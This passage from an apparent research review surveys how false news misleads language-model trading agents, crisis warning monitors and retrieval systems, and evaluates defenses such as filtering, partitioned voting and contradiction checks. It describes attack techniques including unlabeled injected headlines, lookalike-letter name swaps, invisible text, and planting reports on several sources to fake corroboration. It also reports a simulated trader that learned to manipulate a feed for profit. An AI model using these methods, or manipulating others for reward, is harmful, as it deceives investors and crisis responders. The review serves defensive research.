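If the effect is real, attackers can exploit it just by adding a source and urgent wording to a false story. A filter that removed such wording would be a poor defense because genuine breaking news uses it too.

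### Results for other models

In the main tests, Wang and Saxena put the attacker's text at the end of the news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. A real attacker would leave out the label. In a further test, they placed the same text first, as an ordinary headline. This test covered three stocks and used the 12 invented events that had worked best on the main agent.

| Model | Labeled text at the end | Ordinary first headline |
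|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared unaffected when the text had a label, but almost half of its decisions changed when the text looked like ordinary news. The test changed both the label and the text's position, so the results don't show how much each change mattered.

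They also compared three OpenAI models on five of their strongest attacks, using the labeled format and five stocks. These figures are not comparable with those above because they come from different attacks.

| Model | Invented event | Shift in opinion | Invented indicators | Several invented sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
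| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The invented indicators never misled GPT-4o, because its context included real indicators that contradicted them, but the context had nothing to check an invented arrest against. GPT-5 did better on invented events but worse on invented indicators, so the newer model was not safer overall.

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. Wang and Saxena argue that ordinary investors would use a cheap, fast model because news loses its trading value within minutes and an agent may make many decisions a day. That is a good reason to test small models, but the tests don't show how well the best current models would resist.

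### Teams of agents and crowded feeds

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks, with 200 runs under attack for each. In a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to the trader. In an aggregated team, three analysts assessed the stock separately, and another agent combined their views for the trader. In a debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds before the trader decided.

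| Arrangement | Changed from the single agent's plan | Changed from the arrangement's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | – |
| Chain | 29% | 31% |
| Aggregated team | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 75% | 84% |

The right-hand column is the fairer measure because it compares each team with what the same team would have done without false news. Adding agents helped only in some arrangements. In the debate, the analysts seemed to reach a consensus around the false story as they discussed it. In the aggregated team, the trader received a cautious summary and usually took no action. The false story still appeared in the analysts' or evaluators' output in every run of all three arrangements, so the protection came from the trader's final decision.

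The aggregated team's 10 percent may overstate how useful the team would be. Its three analysts read the same feed, so they could not independently corroborate an arrest. Wang and Saxena also didn't test whether the team would act on a true report of an arrest. If it ignored true and false reports alike, it would be safer from fake news but would lose much of the benefit of reading news.

One false report changed the agent's decision in all 60 trials, whether the researchers surrounded it with 12, 60, 120 or 240 other headlines. However, those headlines were invented commentary on the general economy, repeated from a pool of 12, and none contradicted the report. The agent also read the entire feed. A system that retrieved only a few articles might have missed the false one, as most of the forecasters that searched once did.

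### Three studies with different attackers

Other researchers have attacked trading systems using more access than a public post provides. For *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a program that trades ten large US stocks. It combines price forecasts with a language model's judgment of whether each headline is good or bad for the company. The attacker, such as a dishonest editor, can alter the headlines about one stock on a single day.

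The attacker had two methods. One replaced letters in a company's name with lookalikes from the Cyrillic alphabet, so that the program could not match the headline to the stock. This hid true news from the program without adding false news. The other added negative words that were invisible to people viewing the web page but that a program could still read. The researchers simulated these attacks for every stock and day with suitable news over 14 months.

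Without an attack, the program gained 19.2 percent. The swapped letters reduced that gain by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and the hidden words reduced it by 3.2. The most damaging single-day attack reduced it by 17.7 points, while another attack accidentally increased it by 4.6. Altering one day's headlines can have a lasting effect because that day's trades change how much money is available for later ones. The abstract describes the worst case as a loss of "annual returns", although the simulation lasted 14 months. Results also depended on the model. With OpenAI's o3, which usually recognized the altered names, swapping letters changed the final return by only 0.5 points on average.

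In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker more control. It rewrote real Bitcoin news every day for 60 days, learned which changes had affected the trading agent and adjusted its next attempts. It could also alter the agent's instructions, for instance to make the agent overconfident. The attack changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67 percent). Without access to the instructions, it changed 14.

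Liu and colleagues also report a "misinformation exposure rate" of 69 percent. This is the share of retrieved news items that were false, so it isn't comparable with the exposure rates from the forecasting studies. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, incorrectly describes the rate as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision.

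In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured AI agents' profit over one month of trading in about 100 US stocks. An agent that chose its own tools gained 7.8 percent without extra news, 11.6 percent with genuine news and 5.3 percent when the researchers replaced news about selected stocks with false stories. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, gained 5.8 percent with false news. Yan and colleagues think the fixed steps partly protected it, but they don't report a run with only genuine news, so the effect of false news on that agent is unknown. The largest loss, 61 percent, occurred when the researchers falsified the fixed-step agent's record of its own holdings. That attack requires access inside the operator's system, so the loss is weak evidence of the danger from fake news.

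### Why the results cannot be ranked

| Study | What the attacker can do | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Publish a post, which the agent always reads | Share of separate decisions that changed | 62% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one stock's headlines for one day | Change in return over 14 months | Average loss of 3.7 points with swapped letters |
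| Liu and colleagues | Rewrite news daily, learn from the results and alter the agent's instructions | Share of 60 daily decisions that changed | 27% |
| Yan and colleagues | Replace news about selected stocks | Return over one month | Gain fell from 11.6% to 5.3% |

The share of decisions an attack changes can't be converted into a financial loss, because some bad decisions make money. The attack that changes the most decisions therefore isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Another attack that Liu and colleagues tested changed 17 percent of decisions, and the agent's return rose from 23.5 to 52.7 percent. In a two-month simulation by Wang and Saxena, daily false reports that encouraged buying left accounts that started with $10,000 an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, because prices happened to rise. The same reports would have been costly in a falling market.

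Even the two rates of changed decisions, 62 and 27 percent, come from different tasks. Wang and Saxena could invent an arrest and be sure that the agent would read about it. Liu and colleagues' false articles had to stay close to real ones, get past an automated detector and then be retrieved by the agent. Their agent also remembered earlier days, so false news from day 10 could affect its decision on day 30. Ranking the attacks fairly would require testing them on the same agent, stocks and dates while varying the attacker's access one step at a time.

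### When many agents react to one report

A false report might do more damage to a market than these single-agent tests suggest, because many agents could read it at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a report that encouraged buying led the agent to order about $16,000 of stock. It had $20,000 to spend, half of it borrowed. If 1,000 agents with similar accounts all did the same, their orders would total

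1,000 × $16,000 = $16 million.

That figure is neither the attacker's profit nor a predicted price change. To profit, the attacker would also have to trade, for example by buying the stock before posting and then selling it to the agents. The effect on the price depends on how many other people are willing to sell. Investors normally trade billions of dollars' worth of the largest US companies' shares daily, so $16 million in orders might barely move the price. The same orders could sharply raise the share price of a small, rarely traded company.

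The danger comes from correlated reaction, in which many agents make the same trade for the same reason. If 1,000 agents instead bought or sold $16,000 each at random, most of their orders would cancel out. The typical difference between buying and selling grows only with the square root of the number of agents, so it would be

√1,000 × $16,000 ≈ $0.5 million.

One report that made all of them buy would create an imbalance about 32 times as large. Real agents would fall between these extremes because they have different owners, holdings and settings.

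Nobody has measured how similarly deployed agents would react. The best evidence from Wang and Saxena is that the same invented events changed 46 to 72 percent of decisions by four models from three companies. Using different models may therefore provide less variety than an investor would expect. However, Ren and colleagues cite Federal Reserve experiments in which agents built on language models herded less than people did. This eases the concern about traders copying one another, but agents that never watch one another can still react together if they read the same false report. Another study in the survey found that models largely copied an analyst's rating from a report they were given, even when the rating was fake.

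If the agents' purchases raised the price, trend-following programs that had not read the report might also buy, amplifying the first reaction. Wang and Saxena describe this possibility but did not simulate it, because their agent's orders had no effect on prices. Limits on order size or a short delay could reduce the first wave of orders.

A trading program might learn to create such a reaction. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Ren and colleagues gave a simulated trader control of a language model that posted to a social media feed. A second simulated trader bought and sold according to the mood of that feed. The first trader's only objective was to maximize its rewards, and it learned to manipulate the second, raising its own profit by about 50 percent. The test used five days of historical market data and a simple program to judge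 the mood of posts, so it doesn't show that the method would work in a real market.

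## False reports and crisis warning systems

A crisis warning system takes in thousands of reports about wars, disease outbreaks and disasters and turns them into a few alerts. A false report has to get through more steps before it does harm than it would in a market, where one false story can set off many trading programs at once. But the people who receive an alert may evacuate staff, stop food deliveries or put troops on standby.

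### How reports become alerts

Most automated monitors follow roughly the same steps. They collect reports from news sites, official pages, social media or instruments. They then turn each report into a structured record of what happened, where, when and to whom, which is called event coding. They remove duplicates so that ten articles about one explosion don't count as ten explosions. Then they score what is left, for example by counting the attacks in a district or estimating the probability of an outbreak, and send an alert if the score passes a threshold.

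AI systems can misclassify an event even when the report of it is true. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, gave small language models descriptions of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon and compared their answers with those of ACLED, a conflict database that checks its records in several stages. Phrases that made the people involved seem less legitimate changed the models' answers in up to 34 percent of cases in Nigeria and 67 percent in Cameroon, although the event stayed the same. One model, Gemma, coded up to 18 percent of battles as violence against civilians but never coded violence against civilians as a battle. An army or rebel group could therefore affect how a monitor classifies a battle through the wording of its press releases, without inventing anything.

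That weakness may be specific to small, general-purpose models. The four that changed their answers had 3 to 7 billion parameters and were 62 to 79 percent accurate. Two models that Muki and Owolabi fine-tuned on 81,104 African conflict events were 94 to 97 percent accurate, and their answers hardly changed with the wording.

Removing duplicates is hard. GDELT, a database that codes news from thousands of outlets, creates a separate row for each pair of actors and each type of event in a report. A report that names two pairs of actors and fits two event types could become four rows. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) avoided this by counting distinct web addresses instead of rows. This is a sensible way to count articles, but not independent sources. If two other sites copied the false report about the port, it would count three web addresses even though all three reports came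 from the same intruder.

### Monitors that read the news

The largest public system of this kind is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which the World Health Organization (WHO) developed with the European Commission. More than 110 countries use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes how EIOS gathers news, social media posts, official pages and blogs, and uses language software to help staff find signs of a health threat. In 2022 it was taking in 80,000 articles a day from more than 13,000 sources, according to *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS)* (2022), a summary by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

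WHO launched a new version of its public health intelligence system in October 2025. The new version has AI tools for detecting signals and can transcribe and translate radio broadcasts, according to Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system*. Radio is important in places with few news sites, but it also gives attackers another channel for false reports. WHO's Africa office has added a classifier that highlights articles likely to contain a real alert, EIOS (2025) reported in its September newsletter. The 2022 summary also mentioned an experimental misinformation detector based on an article's style and tone. Such a detector would have few cues for flagging a false report written in a sober style and published on a hijacked news site.

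EIOS brings articles to people, who decide what to do about them. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* describes how eight trained staff at the Korean disease control agency search EIOS and other sources every day for unusual reports, which they call signals. They check each signal against press releases, official statements, letters from embassies and the contacts that countries appoint for health emergencies. Only a verified signal becomes an "event". From June to October 2023 the agency screened nearly 100,000 articles and found 425 events. It found eight of them through EIOS an average of 20 days before official notices appeared. Requiring government confirmation first would have kept out many false reports, but it would also have delayed the detection of those eight events by an average of 20 days.

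HDX Signals, run by the United Nations humanitarian office OCHA, monitors datasets on conflict, displacement, hunger and drought in more than 200 locations and sends automated emails when the numbers get significantly worse, according to the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *HDX Signals*. Each dataset has a fixed threshold that triggers an alert. Once the threshold is crossed, the language model GPT-5 writes a headline of about ten words and a short summary, using text from the dataset and linked sources, according to the Centre's *Prompts*.

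HDX Signals bases its conflict alerts on ACLED's data, so people have checked the events before the software counts them. A single false article would have to get past those checks, and one extra event would probably still not produce a significant rise. The summary may be easier to corrupt. OCHA instructs GPT-5 to use only the information it receives, which discourages the model from making things up but also leaves it no way to detect an error in a linked source. A false article could therefore give readers the wrong explanation for a real rise in violence.

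Many disaster warnings start from instruments rather than news reports. To fake an earthquake, an attacker would have to produce signals on many seismometers at the right times, much as false power-grid readings have to fit the physics of the grid. But monitoring systems also pass alerts to one another, as when the WHO receives emails from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System. If one system reads another's alerts along with the original news, the same false report can reach it twice.

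### What one report is worth

To see why copies matter, suppose a relief agency monitors a road that its convoys use. Attackers strike the road on one day in 1,000. A local news page reports half of the real attacks, and on 1 percent of quiet days it reports an attack by mistake. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a report points to a real attack:

LR = P(report | attack) / P(report | no attack) = 0.5 / 0.01 = 50.

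Each independent report multiplies the odds of an attack by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the reports = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Before any report, the odds of an attack are 1 to 999. One report raises them to 50 to 999, a probability of 50/1,049, or about 5 percent. The probability is this low, even though the source is right on 99 percent of quiet days, because 100,000 days would include 100 attacks, which produce 50 true reports, and 99,900 quiet days, which produce 999 false ones.

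| What the monitor has | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One report | 50 to 999 | 5% |
| Two independent reports | 2,500 to 999 | 71% |
| One report and a copy of it | 50 to 999 | 5% |
| One report and a copy, wrongly counted as independent | 2,500 to 999 | 71% |

A second site that copies everything the first one publishes would carry the report whether or not it was true, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the probability at 5 percent. A monitor that counts the copy as independent evidence would raise the probability to 71 percent and cross a 50 percent threshold based on a single report.

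An attacker can do the same damage without any copying. Suppose two news pages are independent, but on one quiet day in 1,000 somebody plants a false report on both. When one page carries a report, the probability of an attack falls only slightly, from 4.8 to 4.4 percent. When both do, it falls from 71 to 19 percent. Honest mistakes on both pages would coincide on only one quiet day in 10,000, so even rare planting would cause most of the false pairs. The monitor's designers could measure how often each page makes mistakes and still badly overestimate how strongly matching reports indicate an attack.

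### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability of an attack, F the cost of a false alarm and M the loss from missing a real attack that an alert would have prevented. Sending an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alert is worthwhile when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

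If a needless stop and a missed attack cost the same, the agency should stop the convoy only when the chance of an attack is above 50 percent. But an attack costs far more than a needless stop. If stopping the convoy for a day costs $10,000 and driving into an attack costs $990,000, the agency should stop it whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 percent. A single report puts that chance at 5 percent, so the agency should stop the convoy, even though 19 out of 20 such alarms will be false.

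The worse the disaster, the lower the warning threshold should be, and the less false evidence an attacker needs to reach it. Counting copies correctly protects a monitor whose threshold lies between 5 and 71 percent, but it doesn't protect the convoy, because one false report is already enough to reach the convoy's threshold. Raising the threshold would make the agency harder to fool, but it would also send drivers into attacks that somebody had reported. The agency may do better to reserve expensive responses for stronger evidence and spend a few minutes on a phone call when it has only one report.

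### Burying a real alarm

An adversary planning an attack wants a monitor that stays quiet or that nobody trusts, and repeated false alarms can destroy that trust. Suppose someone plants enough false reports that the news page announces an attack on 10 percent of days without one, up from 1 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 5, and the probability of an attack after one report is only 0.5 percent. That is below the agency's threshold of 1 percent, so the agency is right to stop reacting to the page, which has become a poor source. The convoy then drives on even when the page reports a real attack.

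Attackers could also overload the staff. Korea's 100,000 articles in five months come to about 650 a day, or roughly 80 for each of the eight people. The Pravda network publishes around 10,000 articles a day. If a network that size got onto a monitor's list of sources and wrote about outbreaks, it could multiply the load by 15. Automatic filters would remove much of this, but at that volume they may also remove the one true report, and a missing alert, unlike a false alarm, doesn't prompt anyone to investigate.

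Rules that limit repeated alerts can also help an attacker. OCHA does not send a signal if HDX Signals detected an identical one in the past six months. This is a reasonable way to keep people from ignoring the emails, but if false data triggered a signal in January, the rule could block the same signal in March, when it was true. In 2024, the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data described an exception for situations that have changed significantly, which would reduce the problem if the software recognizes the change. Nobody appears to have tested this.

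A false denial works more directly. If a convincing statement that the road is open is 50 times as likely on a quiet day as on the day of an attack, it exactly cancels one true report, and the probability of an attack returns to 0.1 percent. The attacks that produced vague answers suggest that documents that merely make the evidence look disputed could have a similar effect.

Suppression is probably easiest where journalists rarely go. Nemkova compared English-language coverage of 22 countries with the number of conflict events ACLED recorded in each from 2020 to early 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap. Many events in Myanmar must have had no English-language article, so a monitor that reads mainly English would have few reports to check a false one against. Collecting local-language reporting would narrow the gap.

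A language model's general knowledge is a poor substitute for the missing news. Nemkova tested whether Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, could predict escalating violence in the seven least-covered countries. Given only the country and the dates, it predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but violence escalated in only 53. A warning issued in every case has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the reader no information. Adding recent counts of conflict events made the model's forecasts worse. An attacker would have little need to hide a real warning from a system that always predicts escalation, because its users would already have learned to ignore it.

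### The argument about nuclear escalation

Some researchers worry that corrupted information could push a military crisis toward nuclear war. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue this cautiously in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A state that wrongly concludes a nuclear attack is imminent may decide to strike first. An adversary who corrupted a machine-learning system could make it misjudge a threat, and faster decisions would leave less time to find the mistake.

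These risks can arise even if AI does not control nuclear weapons. Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, such as the US satellites that watch for both kinds of attack, so an error in a conventional system can have nuclear consequences. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes the related point that language models used for ordinary military analysis can amplify other inputs to a nuclear decision. Chernavskikh and Palayer call the subject relatively underexplored.

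*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025, in Foreign Affairs) describes how officials try to verify a possible attack detected by US early-warning systems. They may look at satellite data, but also at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. An adversary can manipulate social media and foreign news far more easily than a military satellite. Planted material could therefore appear to corroborate a technical error that officials would otherwise have dismissed. They would have very little time to notice the mistake, since an intercontinental missile can arrive within half an hour, and US law lets a president order a launch without consulting anyone.

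The third version is another case of the burying problem, in which the harm comes from the volume of false reports. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herbert Lin notes that language models can now easily produce text, images and video. Lin argues that a flood of plausible fakes would overload analysts, who have to treat each lead as potentially meaningful, and leave leaders less time to decide.

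One counterargument is that many barriers stand between a false report and a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgment. US law calls for a human in the loop, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 on human control over nuclear decisions. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Strategic warning was also still mostly human work in April 2025, when *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. The Pentagon has since opened a platform of AI tools to its employees, so this may soon change.

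Independent sensors are a warning system's strongest protection against false reports. In peacetime the prior probability of a nuclear attack is so small that a false report that multiplies the odds by 50 hardly matters. In a severe crisis the prior might be 1 in 100, and the same report would raise the probability to 34 percent. But if a radar that would miss only one real launch in 100 detects nothing, the probability falls to about 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a false news story alone is unlikely to start a nuclear war, provided that the radar works and somebody checks it.

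Radar can't check a claim about what an enemy intends to do next week. The AI Frontiers article concedes that AI-made deceptions have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It warns that maneuvering missiles could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. On this point it largely agrees with Dumbacher, who also notes that the United States has safeguards to keep the launch decision in human hands. The article is therefore much more convincing against the fear that a machine will launch missiles than against the fear that a frightened leader will act on a false report. Dumbacher adds that people with average knowledge of AI tend to defer to its output, even on national security, which makes human judgment a less certain protection.

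### What has happened so far

The best-known nuclear false alarm involved no adversary. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the supervisor on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The case is evidence both that automated warning systems can fail badly and that a person can stop such an error from going further.

Deliberate deception has also occurred in a nuclear crisis. In October 2022, Russia falsely claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarizes Polina Sinovets's argument that President Putin wanted to justify in advance the possible use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from southern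 Kherson. The false claims are well documented, but their purpose is her interpretation. No radar or satellite could quickly refute the claims because they were about a plan.

| Case | Status | Deliberate falsehood? | Automated monitor involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile alarm, 1983 | Happened | No | Yes |
| Fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, 2022 | Happened | Yes | None reported |
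| Russian "dirty bomb" claims, 2022 | Happened, though the motive is an interpretation | Yes | None reported |
| AI-made half-truths during the fighting between India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Happened, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank | Probably in part | None reported |
| AI that wrongly detects a nuclear attack in early-warning data | Dumbacher's scenario | Not necessarily | Yes |
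| Lin's three routes to nuclear escalation | Hypothetical | Yes | Varies |

Neither Dumbacher nor Drollette describes a case in which someone deliberately corrupted an automated crisis monitor's data and so caused or prevented an alert. The dirty-bomb campaign comes closest, but it targeted governments and the public. The absence of such a case from their accounts is weak evidence that these attacks don't happen, because a planted report that triggered an alert could pass for an honest mistake, and one that prevented an alert might leave nothing to investigate.

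*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI that gathers and analyzes public information for intelligence and security work. The studies covered collection and analysis well but neglected verification, and researchers had tested the AI agents only when nobody was trying to deceive them.

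## Detecting and outvoting false data

Researchers have built and attacked several defenses for other systems that retrieve documents. Some remove suspicious passages before the model reads them, and others limit how much one passage can change the answer. Operators can also check where a report came from, which its text may not reveal.

### Removing suspicious passages

Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails are commercial filters for retrieved passages, but they look for hidden instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant text, so they would find little to flag in a soberly written false report. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie turned their fabrication check into a filter that deleted every retrieved passage the forecasting model judged to be invented. The same model then forecast from the remaining passages. In 5 percent of cases the filter deleted every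 passage, so the model had to forecast from the question alone.

The filter removed 99.7 percent of the false articles. Forecast reversals on stock questions fell from 74 to 23 percent, about the rate of chance reversals when the false article never reached the model. The filter also eliminated the 25-point loss in accuracy that the false article had caused on ForecastBench questions where the attacker's direction proved wrong.

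The filter also removed 34 percent of genuine passages and 47 percent of genuine articles about fresh news. When there was no attack, it changed 27 percent of decisions. Rerunning the system without the filter changed 18 percent by chance, so the filter accounts for about 9 percentage points. Only 37 percent of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on stayed that large and kept their direction. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but the unprotected stock forecasts were no better than chance, so there was little accuracy to lose.

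This kind of filter assumes that false text reads differently from genuine text. Zhang and Stadie evaded it with false articles that stayed closer to real reporting. The filter caught only 35 percent of these, and the reversal rate was 32 percent with or without it. Such articles are less persuasive than wholly invented ones, so the filter still reduced the attacker's best reversal rate from 74 percent to 32 percent.

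Other filters compare the passages with one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups, without extra calls to a language model. It becomes unreliable when the search retrieves only a few false documents, and it may delete genuine documents because they agree with each other. The port report is a single article, so it would not form a group.

### Outvoting a false article

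*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced partitioned retrieval in a system called RobustRAG and tested it on the top ten results from Google Search. The model answers the question ten times, using only one passage each time, and the software combines the answers.

For a multiple-choice question, the software counts one vote per passage. Let k be the number of passages and k′ the number the attacker controls. Planting k′ passages pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving k − k′ genuine votes. If the leading answer among those votes is ahead of the runner-up by more than k′, nothing in the planted passages can change the result. If one of ten passages is planted and the nine genuine votes split 6 to 3, the attacker can only narrow the result to 6 to 4. If three are planted and the seven genuine votes split 5 to 2, the attacker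 can force a tie, so the guarantee fails.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as votes for the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent keywords alone.

On multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, which covers recent news, Llama-2-7B scored 79 percent without the defense and 78 percent with it. For 69 percent of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer against any attacker who controls one passage in ten, even one who knows every detail of the defense. When the models had to write short answers, the guarantee covered only 31 to 38 percent of the questions. Without retrieval, those models answered 2 to 8 percent of the same questions correctly, so the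 protection can't have come from facts learned in training.

RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system, and its guarantee no longer holds once half the passages are false. It also struggles when the answer depends on facts in several documents, because no single passage contains the whole answer. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) later compared RobustRAG with ordinary retrieval on HotpotQA's multi-document questions. With no attack under way, GPT-4o answered 81 percent of them using ordinary retrieval and 43 percent using RobustRAG.

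Zhang and Stadie adapted the idea to forecasting. Their software divided the passages in the archive into eight parts, made one forecast from each part and reported the median, which is the average of the fourth and fifth forecasts when all eight are in order. If uncorrupted forecasts give an event a probability of 0.3 and corrupted ones give it 0.9, the median stays at 0.3 with up to three corrupted forecasts, rises to 0.6 with four and reaches 0.9 with five or more.

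| Corrupted forecasts out of eight | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Three corrupted forecasts push the mean past one half but leave the median where it was. A fourth moves the median to 0.6. Real forecasts also differ from one another, so even a corrupted minority can move the median a little. If the five honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, adding three corrupted ones at 0.9 raises the median from 0.3 to 0.45. As long as fewer than half of the forecasts are corrupted, the median stays within the range of the honest ones.

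In the experiment, partitioning cut reversals from 82 to 14 percent. That comparison overstates the benefit, because all eight forecasts received the article in the first case and only one did in the second. When the systems searched for themselves on ForecastBench questions, a single unprotected forecast reversed 22 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the partitioned system.

Partitioning again weakened the response to true news, with the system reacting about a third less to a genuine new article. A true scoop, like a false report, is a single article, so it reaches only one of the eight forecasts. If the port explosion had been real, the other seven forecasts would have outvoted the one that read the first report. When there was no attack, partitioning changed 21 percent of decisions, while rerunning the unprotected eight-forecast system changed 9 percent.

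This defense also failed against an attacker who planned for it. When the attacker placed false articles in several parts of the archive, the reversal rate rose from 15 to 38 percent, which was no better than the rate for an ordinary median of eight forecasts on the same questions.

### Using both defenses together

An attacker can beat the filter by writing subtler articles, or the median by planting more of them, but neither tactic works well against the other defense. Zhang and Stadie therefore combined the defenses by running the filter inside each of the eight parts. Four false articles then reversed 11 percent of opposing forecasts when they were wholly invented and 7 percent when they were subtler, compared with about 9 percent that reverse by chance.

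Sixteen of the subtler articles raised the rate to 18 percent, which counted as a defeat under a rule the researchers had set in advance. With partitioning alone, the rate was 26 percent. The size of the increase is uncertain because these figures come from only 42 questions. The researchers did not try more than sixteen articles.

| With no attack under way | Eight forecasts, unprotected | Partitioned | Partitioned and filtered |
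|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differ from the unprotected system's | 9% (chance) | 25% | 29% |
| Forecasts too small to act on | 62% | 70% | 76% |
| Genuine passages removed | None | None | 39% |
| Model calls per forecast | 8 | 8 | 48 |

The combination works only for an operator who controls the index, the searchable collection. The operator has to assign every passage to a part before the search begins and then confine each forecast to its own part. The relief agency could do this with the feeds its monitor copies. But a system that sends its queries to a web search engine can't divide the engine's index, and all ten of its agents may find the same false article. AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system both search the open web, so the filter is the only one of these defenses they can use.

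The original RobustRAG avoids this problem by splitting up the results of a single search. A forecaster whose agents each run several searches would need to stop them from sharing sources. For example, it could assign each website to just one of ten agents, but then every agent would discard about nine-tenths of what it found. Zhang and Stadie list isolating sources among the controls they did not test.

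### Newer ways to handle conflicting documents

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts from ordinary search results. The model answers from each document separately, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, on the assumption that a high search ranking is hard to fake. For example, if the first three of five documents agree, and so do the first, second and fifth, the software keeps the first three.

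In one test with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy without an attack was 76 percent with the defense and 77 percent with ordinary retrieval. When the attacker controlled the last of ten documents, accuracy was 76 percent with the defense and 64 percent without it. When the attacker controlled the first document, the figures were 70 and 49 percent. The attack used injected instructions, but Shen and colleagues report a similar pattern for false statements.

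They also prove that, as the number of documents grows, the chance of keeping a false one shrinks toward zero, provided that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. The second condition is hard to meet. With eight genuine documents, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two of them less than about 6 percent of the time, and this limit falls as more documents are added. The checker they used was wrong on about 9 percent of ordinary test pairs and 30 percent of deliberately hard ones. Not all of those errors would matter here, but the checker may well be too inaccurate for the proof to apply.

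The method also assumes that a false document contradicts the genuine ones. The port report would not have contradicted the strike notice or the dredging notice, since both are compatible with an explosion. Only the harbor log contradicted it, and the search had left that log out.

ShieldRAG (November 2026) tries to find the missing evidence with a second search. It first drops documents that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question, then has the model answer from each remaining document alone. It builds a new query from each answer, and the second search excludes the documents that produced those answers. The model removes unsupported claims from the new results, writes down what it learned about the subject in training, and answers from both.

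Wei and colleagues used a mixture of three attacks to plant five documents per question in a system that retrieved five at a time. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. TrustRAG, the best of the four earlier defenses they tested, removes groups of near-identical passages and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
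| No defense | 10% | 30% | 36% |
| RobustRAG | 12% | 29% | 35% |
| TrustRAG | 45% | 68% | 75% |
| ShieldRAG | 57% | 77% | 80% |
| No retrieval at all | 56% | 81% | 82% |

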